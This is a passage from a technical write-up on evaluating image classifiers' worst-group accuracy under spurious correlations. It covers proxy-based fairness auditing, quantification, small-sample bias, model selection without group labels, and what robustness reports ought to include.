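which is 60% in the example. Finding $p_1$ and $p_0$ requires group labels on some flagged and some unflagged images.

This correction fails if the flags are related to the classifier's mistakes. That is likely, because many methods infer groups from mistakes or fragile predictions. Suppose the aligned images in the flagged group mostly show small or blurry birds, and the classifier gets only half of them right. Its measured accuracy on the group is then about 54%, below the true 60%. If the test instead flags the easier conflicting images, on which the classifier is 75% accurate, the measured accuracy is about 88%. In the extreme case, an evaluator defines the minority as the images that the tested classifier gets wrong, and the measured accuracy is 0% for any classifier that makes mistakes.

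Detection rates from one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun, in which the class is one of four kinds of scene and the spurious attribute is a kind of object in the scene. In one version, objects of the same kind always look much the same; the sports equipment, for example, is a golf ball. In the other, each kind includes three types of object, so networks learn the spurious attribute more slowly.

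Three methods that infer groups without group labels assigned more of the minority examples to the majority when the attribute was slow to learn. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 55.8% with the slow attribute and 63.5% with the faster one, while ordinary training's was 29.3% and 21.9%. The slow attribute therefore misled ordinary training less but was harder for JTT to correct.

### Auditing fairness with guessed group membership

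Fairness auditors have studied the same problem for longer, because they often have to compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. For example, US credit card and car loan companies have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but are not allowed to require applicants to state their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how a US regulator guessed borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. These guesses supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, but later comparisons suggested that the method exaggerates racial gaps.

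A *proxy* is a recorded feature, such as an address, that helps predict group membership. The usual method assigns each person to a group if their predicted probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, leaves out anyone below the threshold, and compares the groups' approval rates. Chen and colleagues explain this method's bias with an invented town. Its rich neighbourhood has 70 people of an advantaged race and 30 of a disadvantaged one, and its poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A threshold of 50% assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged race and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged race.

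If a bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the two groups' true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. The threshold method estimates these rates as 100% and 0%, widening the gap because neighbourhood determines both the loan decision and the guess about race. Randomly misassigning 30% of each group would instead shrink the gap to 16 points.

Chen and colleagues' alternative is a *weighted estimator*, which counts each person towards both groups in proportion to the predicted probabilities. They also consider a bank that favours the disadvantaged race within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood, it approves 80% of the disadvantaged race and 70% of the advantaged race. In the poor one, it approves 30% and 20% respectively. The last column of the table follows from their formula.

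| Bank's policy | True gap | Threshold method | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours the disadvantaged race within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The weighted estimator is exact for the first bank because people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their race. In general, its error for group *u* is

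$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A=u],\,Y\mid Z)\right]}{\Pr(A=u)},$$

where *A* is the true group, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the proxy. The numerator measures how far group and outcome are still related among people with the same proxy.

Chen and colleagues estimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the census tract as the proxy. The threshold method overestimated the gaps, and the weighted estimator underestimated them. A lower threshold reduced the overestimate, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because it happened only where two opposite biases partly cancelled. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

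For an image classifier, the outcome is whether it classifies an image correctly. In the running example, with Kumar's flag as the proxy, the weighted estimator puts accuracy on conflicting images at 85.8%, which is further from the true 60% than the 82.2% for flagged images alone. The estimator fails because the classifier is much less accurate on conflicting images than on aligned images with the same flag.

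The weighted estimator assumes that group membership makes no difference to accuracy once the proxy is known. The earlier correction for mixing instead assumes that the proxy makes no difference once the group is known. Chen and colleagues note that the first assumption holds automatically if the proxy includes everything that determines the outcome. For a classifier, this would mean predicting the group from the full image and its class label, with a correct probability for each image. Probabilities that are correct only on average do not guarantee that the assumption holds.

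### Bounds and share estimates

An auditor who doesn't want to make either assumption can calculate bounds. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) summarises work by Kallus and colleagues (2020) on combining two datasets, one with outcomes and proxies and one with groups and proxies. No person's outcome and group are recorded together. Kallus and colleagues showed that reliable estimates are infeasible unless the proxy is highly informative about the outcome or the group, and derived upper and lower bounds for when both datasets come from the same population.

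Such bounds can be wide, as the second bank shows. In the rich neighbourhood, 73% of people get a loan and 70% belong to the advantaged race, so between 43 and 70 of the 100 residents belong to the advantaged race and get a loan. In the poor neighbourhood, the number is between 0 and 27. The gap in approval rates could therefore range from 94 points in favour of the advantaged race to 14 points against it. In the bird example, the flags are consistent with an accuracy of 36% to 100% on conflicting images.

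Fabris and colleagues narrow the answer by estimating shares, which they call *quantification*. They show that a group's accuracy follows from its share in two sets of examples. For one class of birds,

$$\text{minority accuracy}=\frac{\text{minority share of correctly classified images}}{\text{minority share of all images}}\times\text{class accuracy}.$$

In the running example, this is 3.22% divided by 5%, times 93.25%, which is 60%. The calculation doesn't require knowing which individual images are conflicting, which is an advantage when the groups are defined by race or health. In some of their experiments, Fabris and colleagues estimated disparity precisely with models that were poor at guessing an individual's group.

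The formula is sensitive to small errors, however. If the estimated share among correctly classified images is half a point too high, the minority's accuracy comes out as 69%. Fabris and colleagues' procedure for approval rates avoids some of this sensitivity. Adapted to birds, it has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a small auxiliary set with group labels, and separate the images it gets right from those it gets wrong.
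2. On each part, train an estimator of the minority's share, such as the adjusted count or expectation-maximisation.
3. Separate the images without group labels in the same way, and estimate the share among the correct images, $p_c$, and among the mistakes, $p_e$.
4. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *A*, calculate the minority's accuracy as
$$\frac{p_c A}{p_c A+p_e(1-A)}.$$

The same half-point error in $p_c$ now gives 63% instead of 69%, because it raises both the numerator and the denominator. The minority makes up 29.6% of the mistakes, and overestimating this share by 5 points gives 56%.

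If the auxiliary set were a random sample of the target data, one could measure each group's accuracy on it directly. Quantification is for cases where the proportions have changed. The threshold method and the weighted estimator are the two simplest quantification methods, and neither corrects for the guesses' error rates. Fabris and colleagues compared six methods in five settings with practical difficulties, such as changing populations and small samples, and report that quantification measured gaps in approval rates better than earlier approaches. They left group accuracies to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about worst-group accuracy.

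### Small groups and the lowest of several scores

When a group is small, the estimate of a classifier's accuracy on it is imprecise even if every group label is correct. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land. If a classifier's measured accuracy on them is 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%. The training set has 56 such images, and with that many the interval would run from about 47% to 73%. A 10-point difference between two classifiers tested on separate groups of 56 images could easily be chance.

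Reported worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy scores. Suppose two groups of 56 images both have a true accuracy of 60%. Chance will usually make one score lower than the other, and the evaluator reports the lower one, which averages about 56%.

The bias in measured worst-group accuracy is negligible when one group is far worse than the others, because chance rarely changes which group comes last. It is largest when all the groups have similar accuracy, as they do when a robust method succeeds. For example, with four groups of 133 images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% on one group and 95% on the others would score about 60% on the worst group, on average. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% on every group would score about 82%. The measured improvement would be about 22 points instead of 25.

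The bias also grows with the number of groups. Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 points with eight, and 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. They attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of choosing settings that suit many groups at once.

Part of it may come from taking a minimum over more groups. SpuCoSun's test set has about 250 images per group, and 12 of its groups are minorities. If all 12 had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average nearly 5 points below that. Retraining with new random seeds does not remove this error, because every run uses the same test images.

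An evaluator can avoid the downward bias by finding the worst group on half of the images and measuring its accuracy on the other half. But if the evaluator picks the wrong group, the result tends to be too high. Each score is also based on only half as many images.

### Choosing a model on too few minority images

By contrast, choosing the best of many models inflates the score, because the highest score is partly due to luck. The effect is extreme when the validation set has only two images from a minority group, as in most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used. The group's score can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 30% gets both images right 9% of the time. With 20 such models whose errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores 100%.

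Delzer and Bender chose most of their models by the average of the four groups' validation accuracies. On one of their versions of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from two hospitals, an ordinary classifier got 198 of 200 validation images right, but its average group accuracy was only 75.0% because the two images it got wrong each carried an eighth of the total weight. On the test images, where the groups were much larger and equal in size, the average was 55.3%.

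Selecting models by validation score also resulted in worse choices. P-ClArC, one of the methods tested, finds the direction in a network's features that represents the spurious attribute and removes it at a chosen layer. For one of the tasks with blond hair as the class, validation accuracy was highest when the direction was removed at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On the follicle images, the selected model had a test average of 76.6%, while an otherwise identical model with a different estimate of the direction reached 81.1%.

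Wrong group labels made it even harder to choose a model. RR-ClArC, a related method, trains the network to be less sensitive to the same direction. On the watermark task, with labels from SpRAy, the 20 models with the best validation scores varied widely in test accuracy, and their validation scores did not reflect this. The selected model averaged 57.0%, compared with 68.7% for the one selected using true labels. Another of the 20 would have done about as well as the model selected using true labels, so training had produced a good model despite the noisy labels, but those labels prevented Delzer and Bender from identifying it.

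Group DRO and DFR were less affected, probably because they have few settings to search, which makes it less likely that one fits two validation images by luck.

Contaminated groups can mislead model selection even when there are plenty of images. Suppose a third classifier correctly classifies 78% of conflicting images and 84% of aligned ones. If 36.6% of the inferred minority is truly conflicting, and the flags are unrelated to mistakes within each group, the third classifier scores 81.8% on the inferred minority and the first scores 82.2%. The evaluator would choose the first, although it is 18 points worse on the true minority.

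### Checking the inferred groups instead

Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models and found that, even within the recommended ranges, the worst settings gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. On UrbanCars, a benchmark of car pictures with two spurious attributes, choosing settings carefully improved on previously published worst-group results by 23% on average.

This search takes about 100 times as much computation for methods that infer groups, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups and then training a new model on them. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the inferred groups directly, by applying the inference step to validation images with known groups and measuring how often it correctly labels an image as majority or minority. This accuracy correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy on the three datasets they examined,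 though somewhat less strongly for one method, SPARE. The shortcut saves computing time but still requires group labels on the validation set.

How accuracy ranks detection methods also depends on the validation set's mix rate, the share of its images that come from minority groups. If that share is 5%, a method that labels every image as majority is 95% accurate. Kumar's test, at its Waterbirds detection rates, would be 92.4% accurate, so selecting by accuracy would favour the method that finds no minority images. With equal groups, as in the SpuCoSun validation set, Kumar's test would score 82% and the other method 50%. Averaging the detection rates for majority and minority images gives 82% and 50% at any mix rate.

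### Choosing a model without group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, remove group labels from both training and selection. They first train a network on the images alone, without class labels, and then fit a simple linear classifier on its features. This classifier tends to follow the spurious attribute, so its predictions stand in for the missing attribute labels. If *b* is its prediction for an image of class *y*, and there are *K* classes, they score a candidate model *f* by

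$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{b}\Pr\left[f(x)=y\mid y,b\right].$$

For two bird types, this is the average accuracy over four sets: waterbirds the biased classifier labels correctly, waterbirds it labels as landbirds, landbirds it labels correctly, and landbirds it labels as waterbirds. They found that the lowest of these accuracies worked better than the average when there were few classes.

They tested the score on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the type of image corruption was the spurious attribute and 1% of the training images were conflicting. The correlation between the validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82, but it was only 0.69 when they trained the biased network on the class labels from the start. Such a network can fit all its training data, so the sets of images it gets wrong nearly disappear and the score becomes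 ordinary accuracy.

They combined this selection rule with uLA, a training method that uses the same biased classifier. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of the methods they compared. LC trains a biased network alongside the main one, and MaskTune hides the parts of each image that the network relied on and then trains it further.

| Method | Group labels used for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
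|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | 86.7 | 77.8 |
| LC | Yes | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | No | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| MaskTune | No | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| uLA | No | 86.1 | 86.5 |

On CelebA, uLA comes within 2 points of LC without any group labels, although its result varied by 3.7 points between runs. On Waterbirds, it does no better than ordinary training with group labels for selection. The third row shows an earlier method without group labels, by Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang. Their paper, *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations*, reports that it recovers the performance of methods with true group labels, but its scores here are 12 and 9 points below LC's.

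The selection rule can still be contaminated, because the biased classifier also makes mistakes unrelated to the attribute. The rule can also be noisy, because it gives each set equal weight even if the set contains few images. But the score only has to rank the candidates correctly to be useful for choosing a model.

Performance on a group can't be measured during model selection if the group is missing from the validation data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of coloured objects on a robot arm, classified by shape. They left some combinations of shape and colour out of both training and validation, so group labels gave no advantage in choosing a model. When half of the combinations were missing, ordinary training scored 47.7% on a balanced test set, group DRO 46.0% and uLA 80.5%. They attribute uLA's improvement to the training on images alone, and say that identifying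 the attribute in this setting is still unsolved.

### What to report

A report on robustness should give the mix rate of the training, validation and test data separately, along with the conflicting share within each class. These figures are easy to get wrong. Joshi and colleagues list the Waterbirds test set as split 95 to 5, like the training set, although Sagawa and colleagues divided it evenly. A reader who relied on the 95 to 5 split would mistake the first classifier's unweighted test average of 77.5% for its accuracy on data like the training set. The correct figure is 93.25%.

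The report should also say how the researchers obtained each share. They may have fixed it when they built the dataset, counted group labels or estimated it with a classifier. If they counted labels, the report should give the number of labelled images. If they estimated the share, it should give the method and margin of error. If the estimated range for the conflicting share is 3% to 8%, the first classifier's average ranges from 94.0% down to 92.2%, and the report can give both figures.

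A robustness evaluation should report each group's accuracy and number of test images alongside the worst-group score. Readers can then calculate the average accuracy at any test mix rate and judge whether the worst group is large enough for its score to be reliable. If the groups were inferred, the evaluation should also report the fraction of each group that is truly conflicting, measured on data with the same mix rate.

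Changing the mix rate of the training data requires training new models, so readers cannot work out those results for themselves. Tsirigotis and colleagues list group-balanced accuracies, in per cent, at four training mix rates on the corrupted photographs:

| Training mix rate | Group DRO | LC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| 1% | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| 2% | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| 5% | 57.3 | 54.6 |

The leading method changes at every step in the mix rate. Most of the differences are about as large as LC's variation between runs, so the two methods may be equally good at the lower rates. An experiment at a single mix rate could have favoured either method, depending on the rate chosen.
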